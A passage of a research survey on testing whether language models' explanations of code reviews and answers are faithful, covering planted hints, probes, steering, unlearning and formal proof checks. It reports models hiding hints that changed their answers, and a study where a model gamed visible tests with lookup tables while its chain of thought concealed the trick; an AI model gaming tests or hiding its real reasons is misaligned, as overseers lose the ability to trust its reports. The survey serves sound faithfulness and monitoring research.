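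Lu and colleagues describe this reasoning as hallucinated or causally wrong. But the judge had to reject explanations that were too generic or left out an essential causal link, so some of the 725 may be vague rather than false. Among all the flawed explanations, misread code and faulty logic were more common than invented details.

This comparison, like Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's reading of explanations, measures error, and a wrong cause may still be the one that produced the verdict. Llama-3.1-8B looks more suspicious because, with the basic prompt, it recognised over 80% of the vulnerable programs but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. It may have called most code vulnerable and then looked for a reason, but a model that often misreads code could produce the same numbers.

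### Explanations that conflict with the code or themselves

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, looked for errors without comparing explanations with a known cause. Two security experts first read the explanations that four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, gave when reviewing 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. Each vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

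Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of the answers relied on claims that the code shown could not confirm, such as how an unseen function behaves. The abstract reports fabricated or unverifiable claims in about 60% of correct verdicts, but the detailed results don't show how the researchers got that number. The closest figure is for Sonnet 5, where 61% of the claims from outside knowledge, such as references to known vulnerabilities, were wrong.

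Hu and colleagues built VERA, a system that checks explanations automatically. It requires the model to fill in a structured record of the relevant variables, each operation on memory, the resulting state changes and the verdict. Fixed rules compare most of the record with the source code, and a language model checks the parts that need interpretation. The researchers applied VERA to six models and about 850 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions. The table gives the share of records that failed each of four checks.

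| Check | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The record lists the right variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| The trace leaves out no relevant step | 31% | 31% |
| The changes of state match the code | 39% | 39% |
| The verdict follows from the record | 64% | 59% |

Records with right verdicts failed about as often as records with wrong ones. A record fails if it leaves out a relevant variable, so a failure doesn't always mean the model made a false claim.

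It is also unclear how often VERA flags a sound record. Hu and colleagues planted known errors in Sonnet 5's records, and the rules caught every planted error in the changes of state. But their scoring excluded any errors that VERA had flagged before the planting, so false alarms on ordinary records would not have counted. They also report that a language model judging free-form explanations missed 87% of the errors VERA found. However, they describe VERA as checking the structured records, so some of those errors may not have been in the text the judge read.

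Some flawed explanations seem to report a model's mistaken reasoning faithfully. In the study's main example, a model wrongly infers from an outdated comment that the function `cache_remove` frees an entry's memory. The model then reports the next use of the entry as a use-after-free. The real fault comes a few lines later, where the program frees the memory and then writes part of the entry to a log. The explanation is false, but it includes the mistaken premise on which the verdict seems to rest.

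All six models called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, and VERA flagged an error in 98% of these cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised superficial patterns and then invented reasoning to justify a premature verdict, which is a claim about unfaithfulness. However, they did not test when the models settled on their verdicts.

As further evidence, they cite that the models often failed the same check on both the vulnerable and patched versions of a function. This happened in 57% of pairs for the check on whether the verdict follows from the record. But patches usually change only a few lines, so a model could make the same error about the unchanged code both times without its explanation being unfaithful.

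A contradiction within the record is better evidence. In one of Sonnet 5's records, a variable is set to null and then used as a pointer in the next step, yet the model marked the rule against null pointers as satisfied. That conclusion can't follow from the recorded steps, so either the record leaves out what produced it or the model made a mistake while filling in the record. The rate of such contradictions is unknown, because the check on the verdict also fails records that merely lack a supporting step.

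### When the reviewer is right and the label is wrong

Jin and Chen also looked for contradictions in the models' code reviews by having GPT-4o judge whether each explanation supported its verdict, without judging the code itself. GPT-4o's own reviews contained 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it had rejected code that it defended in its explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews contained 147, and in 88% of them it had approved code while describing a fault.

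The prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model may have examined the code more closely while writing the explanation and reached the opposite view. Such an explanation is unfaithful because it reflects the later analysis, not the process that produced the verdict. These contradictions between verdict and explanation are probably the strongest evidence of unfaithfulness in the studies of code reviews and vulnerability reports, although only a language model judged them.

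Jin and Chen also classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting supposedly correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed the program had a logic error, often without giving an input on which it would fail. If the programs were correct, these claims were false.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added Java versions of some programs. It found that many of the programs labelled correct were not. The released tests for one of the three benchmarks had never run, because the code defined the checks but never called them. Even after an audit with stronger tests, further checks exposed defects in 79 programs labelled correct.

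One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed 39 more defective programs. For 29 of them, a model had rejected the program and identified the defect. The original scoring would have counted those rejections as mistakes.

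With corrected labels, the newer models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The averages in the original study were 41.9% and 60.7%. The corrected labels explain only part of the difference, because the newer models' rates were 14.9% and 20.3% even with the original scoring.

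Farrag's newer study also examined 3,643 reviews in which a model had correctly rejected a faulty program. Language models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault. No people checked these judgements, though on test cases the judges recognised all 30 explanations that blamed an unchanged line. Jin and Chen's lower rates of 38% to 75% measured how often models matched the benchmark's bug type, which a model can get wrong while pointing to the right line.

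Even if 99.5% of the explanations are true, fewer may be faithful. In a short function with one planted fault, a capable model that rejected the code because of a comment would probably find the real fault when asked to explain its verdict. As models get better at finding faults, a true explanation becomes weaker evidence of how they reached their verdicts.

### Proofs that two programs are equivalent

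One failing input is enough to justify rejecting a program, but the verdict "equivalent" needs an argument that covers every input. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked models to write such arguments in a form that software could check. Each claim in a proof has the form

$$C \sim D : \Phi \Rightarrow \Phi'.$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are matching pieces of the two programs. If the programs' variables satisfy the relation $\Phi$ before these pieces run, then either both pieces run forever or both finish with the variables satisfying $\Phi'$.

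Renaming `m` to `best` in the original `largest` does not change what the function returns. `m` and `best` both start at 0. If they are equal before an item, the original and the renamed copy compare that item with the same number and make the same choice, so the variables are still equal afterwards. This argument fails at the first step for the original and the repaired version, because on `[-3, -1]` their variables start at 0 and -3.

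The software checks each claim and also checks that what one piece establishes implies what the next piece requires. A model may state a claim as an explicit assumption instead of proving it. A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, then tests the assumption.

Wang and colleagues gave five models 100 pairs of programs in each of two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. One language also reversed its conditions, so that a loop ran while its condition was false. In separate prompts, they asked the models for a verdict with an ordinary explanation and for a proof. The table shows the percentages of verdicts that were correct and of proofs that passed on the first attempt.

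| Model | Verdicts, ordinary conditions | Proofs, ordinary conditions | Verdicts, reversed conditions | Proofs, reversed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99 | 59 | 83 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 53 | 80 | 53 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91 | 45 | 66 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98 | 39 | 96 | 41 |

Every model gave the right verdict at least 66% of the time in each language, while the share of accepted proofs ranged from 36% to 94%. In 377 of the 1,000 cases, a model gave the right verdict but no acceptable proof. The verdict scores may overstate the models' ability, because every pair was equivalent and a bias towards answering "equivalent", like DeepSeek-Coder's, would have raised them.

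With feedback from the checker, the models could correct formatting errors, try to prove their assumptions and revise the whole proof up to twice. The share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7% overall, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus. Wang and colleagues counted the best of up to three proofs and reported no comparison with repeated attempts without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having more tries.

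An accepted proof justifies the verdict regardless of how the model reached it, because the checker examines only the programs and the proof. A model could guess from their similar appearance that two programs are equivalent and find the proof later. In 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 accepted first proofs, the model left the whole argument to the solver. The solver, in turn, follows loops for only a bounded number of repetitions.

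A failed proof doesn't show that the model's explanation was a rationalization. Of Opus's 200 first attempts, 58 contained formatting errors, which are not evidence of how it reached its verdicts. A model may also have a good reason for its verdict but be unable to turn it into a complete proof.

In one example, Opus compared two versions of a program for drawing fractals. In its ordinary explanation, it correctly called them equivalent but claimed that two variables matched at the start of each pass through the outer loop. This was false, because one program reset the variables at the end of a pass and the other at the start of the next. When asked for a formal proof, Opus handled the difference correctly. The false claim may have been an honest mistake or a careless summary of a correct argument, and the later proof can't show which.

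### Checking ordinary explanations with logic

Software can also check explanations that a model did not write as proofs. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate explanations into logical facts, such as where a program defines a variable and where it uses it. A full check has two parts:

$$\text{code} \Rightarrow \text{claims}, \qquad \text{claims} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion}.$$

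Sistla and colleagues checked only whether the claims imply the conclusion. They left it to future work to compare the claims with the code. An explanation of `largest` that begins "`m` starts at the first item" could therefore pass as an argument that the function is correct, even though the code contains `m = 0`.

The test used 20 real bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The software confirmed 36 of those 88, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. Most of the others failed because the translating model left out some of the explanation's claims. On a separate set of 20 equivalence questions, the method caught six of the model's eight wrong verdicts.

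### When a checked argument is enough

A developer deciding what to do with one program usually needs only an argument that has been checked. If `largest([-3, -1])` returns 0, the function needs repair, whatever made the model reject it. If a proof shows that a faster version of a program is equivalent on every input, the developer can accept it even if the model's first verdict was a guess. But the check has to support the verdict, not just each sentence of the explanation, because a model can approve a faulty function with an explanation that is true throughout but leaves out the fault.

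Faithfulness matters when nobody can check the model's argument, or when the question is about the model rather than the program. A team that wants a model to approve changes unattended has to predict the model's verdicts on new code. If those verdicts depend on comments in the code, a record of explanations that were true of the code will give the team false confidence.

A set of reviews can also be unfair even when every explanation is true. Suppose a model looks harder for faults when the contributor is new. Every fault it reports is real, so each rejection is justified, but its explanations never mention that it examined new contributors' code more closely. Testing the code can't reveal this, but running the reviews again with the contributor's details changed could.

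## Stronger evidence for calling a code explanation unfaithful

Researchers use "unfaithful" for results of very different strength. The table orders four claims by how much each implies about the explanation. The ordering is a synthesis and does not come from any one study.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Could the explanation still be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict did not respond to this edit | Repeated runs with and without the edit, with no difference beyond the noise floor | Yes |
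| The verdict does not rely on the explanation | Edits to every group of sentences that could support the verdict, including the stated verdict, and a reason to think a relying model would have changed its answer | Yes, if it accurately reports reasoning the model did elsewhere |
| The model settled on the verdict before the explanation | A measurement taken before the first sentence, and evidence that later reasoning would not have changed the verdict | Yes, if it reports the grounds for the early verdict |
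| A known factor produced the verdict, and the explanation omits or misstates it | Runs with and without the factor, and a check of what the explanation says about it | No, although some researchers call an omission incompleteness |

A researcher doesn't have to establish these claims in order. Macar and colleagues' hint experiment showed that an explanation can omit a decisive cause of the verdict.

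### Planting a cause

The most direct way to know what caused a verdict is to introduce the cause deliberately. The researcher adds a cue, such as a misleading comment, compares the model's reviews with and without it, and checks whether the explanations mention the cue when it changes the verdict. Unlike editing the explanation, this method can also test explanations written after the verdict.

Such cues sway verdicts on code, as misleading comments swayed predictions in *CODECRASH*. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how well eight models detect vulnerabilities in code written in three programming languages. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for framing cues, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for halo effects. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" but could not identify the flaw, so the cue had changed the verdict without improving the analysis. However, *Trusting the Tool*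 (2026) cites Thornton's finding that adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models in 100 samples. A researcher therefore has to confirm that a cue affects the model's verdicts on the programs being tested.

The best figures on disclosure come from question answering. Zaman and Srivastava gave multiple-choice questions to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a hint towards a different answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its explanation left out the hint at least 80% of the time, for every dataset and type of hint.

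With this method, researchers can find only the causes they thought to plant. A model's explanation might mention a conspicuous comment but omit a variable name that affected the verdict just as much.

### Deciding what counts as a mention

The measured rate also depends heavily on who or what decides whether the explanation mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 explanations, all from cases where one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. The questions covered general knowledge and graduate-level science, not code.

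A set of text patterns found a mention of the hint in 74.4% of the explanations. Adding a panel of three language models to check the rest raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, accepted only 69.7%.

The disagreement was greatest when the hint was someone's opinion. The patterns and panel together counted 97.3% of those explanations as disclosing the hint, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. Only the patterns and panel found disclosure in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in 2. The choice of classifier also changed how the 12 models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other.

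The combined method described in *Lie to Me* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if a phrase such as "the professor suggests" matches a pattern, and the panel never reads that explanation. An explanation that mentions the professor's opinion only to dismiss it would therefore pass.

In one of Young's examples, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The patterns count this as disclosure and Sonnet does not. Young considers both readings defensible. But every model in the data had given a different answer without the hint, so the explanation probably misstates the hint's role when it claims that the model reached B independently.

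A code study could preserve this distinction by labeling each explanation as not mentioning the cue, mentioning it but denying or ignoring its influence, or admitting that it affected the verdict. People should check a sample of the labels. Young's study did not include this check.

### When silence may be incompleteness

If an explanation omits a hint only because it is incomplete, as Zaman and Srivastava suggest, the model should mention the hint in some of its other explanations for the same answer.

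To test this, they sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ responses that gave the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a tag in the prompt or a black square beside the answer, more samples made little difference for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor was incompleteness.

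Critics have a good reply. A developer reads one explanation, and it doesn't help that one of 15 others would have mentioned the comment. If a model mentions the hint at random in 13% of its explanations, then

$$\text{faithful@}16 \approx 1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89,$$

even though 87% of the explanations say nothing about it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random disclosure would not produce the steady rise they observed, but any fixed rate between 0 and 1 produces one. They also argue that random disclosure would lead to similar growth for every type of hint. A rate near zero would keep the curve almost flat, so different rates of disclosure could explain the differences between hints.

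The judge adds further uncertainty. Measured against the researchers' own labels, most of the mentions it reported were false (36% precision), and it missed most of the real ones (31% recall). If a judge wrongly reports a mention in 5% of explanations, faithful@16 reaches 0.56 for a model that never mentions the hint. The flat curves suggest that such errors were rare for the tag and the black square, but they may have been more common for the professor. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their comparisons with other faithfulness tests on explanations that contained no hint words, and those conclusions held.

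### Separating the two routes of influence

Their other argument uses causal mediation, which measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the explanation. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought the model writes for each, and $p$ the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. The two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

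The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the chain the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the effect of replacing that chain with the one the model wrote with the hint, while leaving the hint itself out.

Suppose a comment saying "reviewed, correct" appears above the faulty `largest`, and $p$ is the probability that the model answers "correct". With invented numbers, $p$ might be 0.04 when the code has no comment and the explanation was written without one. Adding only the comment might raise $p$ to 0.10, and replacing only the explanation with one written under the comment's influence might raise it to 0.70. The direct effect is then 0.06 and the indirect effect 0.66, so most of the comment's influence passes through the explanation.

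With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect (one that acts through the explanation) in every combination of the three smaller models and three sets of questions, even though the explanations didn't mention the hint. The tag influenced answers mainly directly, while the black square did so mainly through the explanation. With the tag, Qwen3-32B's explanations made the hinted answer less likely.

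These results are good evidence that such explanations aren't purely post-hoc, but they don't show that the explanations mention the hint. An explanation that passes on a comment's influence without mentioning the comment can mislead a developer more than an explanation the model ignores.

The indirect effect may also include the copying that Garcia found, so a researcher should remove the stated answer from both explanations before calculating the effects.

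### Erasing a step from the model

When a researcher deletes a sentence from an explanation, the model may still retain the information in it. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that information from the model. For each step separately, they trained the model for five rounds to make the step's content words less likely, then asked for the answer with no chain of thought. If erasing any step changed the answer, they counted the whole chain as faithful.

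The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about science, sport and general knowledge. Depending on the model and dataset, erasing a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the questions, while adding mistakes to the written chain changed the answer for 16% to 65%. Erasing had the larger effect in 12 of 16 comparisons.

The training might also have damaged unrelated knowledge. To check this, Tutek and colleagues asked 20 other questions from the same dataset after each erasure, and about 95% to 99.5% of the answers stayed the same. Even these small changes can add up, because a chain has about five steps and a change after any one of them counts. If each erasure changes 4% of answers by accident, five independent erasures would change at least one answer for

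$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 18\%$$

of the questions. The accidents may not be independent, but the 22% at the bottom of the range is hard to interpret without a comparable baseline.

An unchanged answer is inconclusive for other reasons. Tutek and colleagues note that the erasure may have failed, or that the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. The score can support a claim that a stated step matters, but a low score is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

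Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic limit in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The method erases only what the explanation states, so it can't reveal a factor that the explanation leaves out, such as the comment above `largest`.

Sun and colleagues also trained three models to score higher on one faithfulness test and measured their scores on others. In 47 of 55 comparisons, training on the erasure test improved scores on tests that use the text. Training on one text-editing test improved scores on another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. The tests evidently have something in common, but they are not interchangeable.

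Erasure is better suited to general knowledge than to details of the code in the prompt, because the model can reread those details after the erasure training. For example, it can still read that `m` starts at 0. A researcher could instead erase general knowledge that a review depends on, such as what a library function does when its input is empty.

### Reading a verdict before the explanation

To test whether a model's verdict is already determined, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally at each position in the text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from these numbers.

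Cox and colleagues took activations from just before the chain of thought on their yes-or-no questions. They averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no":

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

The more closely the activations for a new question align with the direction $\mathbf{w}$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social judgements. On logic problems, where the chain of thought usually helped most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

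A high AUROC shows that the final answer is predictable before the explanation, but not that the model uses what the probe detects. These models usually answered correctly, so a probe could score well by detecting features of the question that correlate with the right answer. On code, it might learn that long programs tend to be faulty. Its score would then suggest an early verdict even if the model had not formed one.

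Steering tests whether the direction matters. The researcher adds a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ while the model writes:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{w}.$$

Positive values of $\alpha$ push towards "yes" and negative values towards "no". Cox and colleagues compared steering along $\mathbf{w}$ with adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction, since any large disturbance can change answers. Steering along $\mathbf{w}$ changed more answers in all five models. In one example, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it had been pushed towards.

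Such inventions show that a model can write reasons for an answer imposed on it, but not how often it does so normally. Many of the steered explanations were also incoherent. In a sample of 200, the automated judge found 108 with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues steered the model throughout its response, including while it wrote the final answer. Some of the effect may therefore have come from steering the answer directly rather than through an early decision. If the steering stopped before the answer, any remaining effect could not have come from steering the answer directly.

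The results for gpt-oss-20b show most clearly that a model may not use an answer that a probe can decode. The probe's AUROC on anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering changed hardly any more answers than the unrelated direction did. *ChainSearch* (2026) trained probes on an artificial search task to predict whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC was about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The paper similarly warns that a direction that predicts well may not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

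Even a real early leaning can change. The five smaller models' answers on anachronisms could be predicted almost perfectly in advance, yet a misleading chain of thought overturned more than half of them. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly". For `largest`, a model might lean towards "correct" after reading the loop, then change its answer while working through `[-3, -1]`. If it keeps its answer, the probe alone can't show whether the model used the explanation to check that answer or merely to justify it.

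*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, probes could identify the final answer to easy questions long before a monitor could tell it from the text. On difficult science questions, both models showed signs of genuine reasoning. Expressions of backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so they probably reflected some genuine reasoning.

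### Probing for the influence of a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with planted hints. They ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled a response "motivated" if the hint had switched the answer, and "aligned" if the model chose the hinted answer either way. They then trained probes to detect motivated responses, using only explanations that didn't mention the hint.

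Before the model had written anything, the probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. After the chain of thought, they separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5 nano did by reading the whole text. Detecting motivated responses is closer to what a code reviewer needs than predicting the verdict, because the labels record whether a known factor changed the answer.

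A probe could predict that a model will switch answers by detecting uncertainty rather than rationalization, since a model that is unsure of its answer is probably easier to sway. The researchers leave open which features their probes use and whether those features contribute to the behaviour. They found that probes could often recover which answer the hint had suggested even when the model didn't follow it. For code, detecting the comment "reviewed, correct" in a model's activations would show that the model had read the comment, but not that the comment had affected its verdict.

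### Measuring the flow of information

Jia and colleagues set out three conditions for a faithful chain of thought $C$, given a prompt $P$ and an answer $A$. The chain should leave little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ should be low. Once the chain is known, the prompt should tell us almost nothing more about the answer:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0.$$

The answer should also depend causally on the chain. This approach was tested on code repair, using Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Each model received a faulty program and some visible tests, and was rewarded during training for passing them. It could pass by repairing the program or by writing a lookup table that returned the expected answers.

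The smaller model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. It often produced lookup tables but almost never revealed this strategy in its chain of thought. In one example, it wrote in its chain of thought that the program should compare parts of two grids and include error handling, but the final program contained only stored answers to the eight visible tests. The larger model behaved similarly.

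This is strong evidence of unfaithfulness because the shortcut is visible in the program itself. However, the model may have thought of the table only when it began writing the final program, so the experiment doesn't show that it had chosen the shortcut before writing the chain.

Jia and colleagues then changed the training so that only positions in the chain of thought contributed directly to parameter updates. The models still wrote lookup tables, but they disclosed them far more often in their chains of thought. A pattern search and a language-model judge gave similar results. The pattern search counted a table as disclosed if the chain also contained lookup code, which makes the trick visible but may not amount to admitting it.

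Their estimates of information flow mostly moved in the same direction as disclosure, but one of them, which compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the prompt, becomes unstable when the model is almost certain. The researchers prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, though they describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses an estimator that gives, on average, a lower bound on the information shared by the reasoning and the output, so a low value can't establish that the output ignored the reasoning.

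Like the definition in *CASE*, the requirement that the prompt add almost nothing also counts against a model that looks back at the code before giving its verdict.

### A combined standard

A stronger case combines a planted cause, repeated runs, a neutral control and a careful reading of the explanations. This standard draws on the methods above and does not appear in any single source.

Return to the original `largest`, which starts with `m = 0`. A researcher has the model review it 50 times without a comment, 50 times with "reviewed, correct" above it, and 50 times with a neutral comment of the same length, such as "utilities, lists". The results are invented:

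| Comment | Verdict "correct" | Explanations that mention the comment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 50 | – |
| "reviewed, correct" | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| "utilities, lists" | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| None, run again afterwards | 2 of 50 | – |

With the planted comment, the explanation typically says that the loop keeps the larger of `m` and each item, so the function returns the largest item. The difference between 2 and 45 is far too large to be ordinary variation. Adding a neutral comment doesn't change the verdict, so the effect doesn't come from added text alone. Removing the planted comment restores "incorrect", so the model and its settings probably stayed the same between batches.

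If the model answers "correct" 4% of the time without the comment, only about 2 of the 45 "correct" verdicts could have occurred anyway. Ignoring sampling error, at least 43 of the 45, or about 96%, depended on the comment.

This evidence supports the claim that a known factor produced the verdict and that the explanation omits it. It does not show that the model had reached the verdict "correct" before explaining, or that the verdict didn't depend on the explanation. The comment may have led the model to skip the starting value and write a false argument, and the model may then have based its verdict on that argument. To test this, the researcher can remove the comment, keep the explanation without its stated verdict, and ask for the verdict again.

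The claim that the explanations are unfaithful would fail if the neutral comment changed the verdict just as often as the planted one. It would also fail if the explanations disclosed the planted comment in other words, such as "the author has already checked this", or if the provider showed only a summary of the model's reasoning and the full text mentioned the comment. The claim would fail too if the planted comment had added an assumption about the input, as "reviewed, correct for non-negative lists" does.

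An explanation such as "a comment calls this correct, but I checked independently" would misstate the comment's influence rather than omit the comment, because the model's own check almost always leads to "incorrect" in runs without the comment. A search for the word "comment" would still count this explanation as disclosure.

Zaman and Srivastava's objection would still apply, since the model might have left out the comment only to keep its explanation short. The researcher could repeat the reviews and ask the model for everything that affected its verdict, including text outside the code. If the model then regularly named the comment, brevity would plausibly explain why it had left the comment out before. A developer given only the short explanation would still not have known why the model approved the function.
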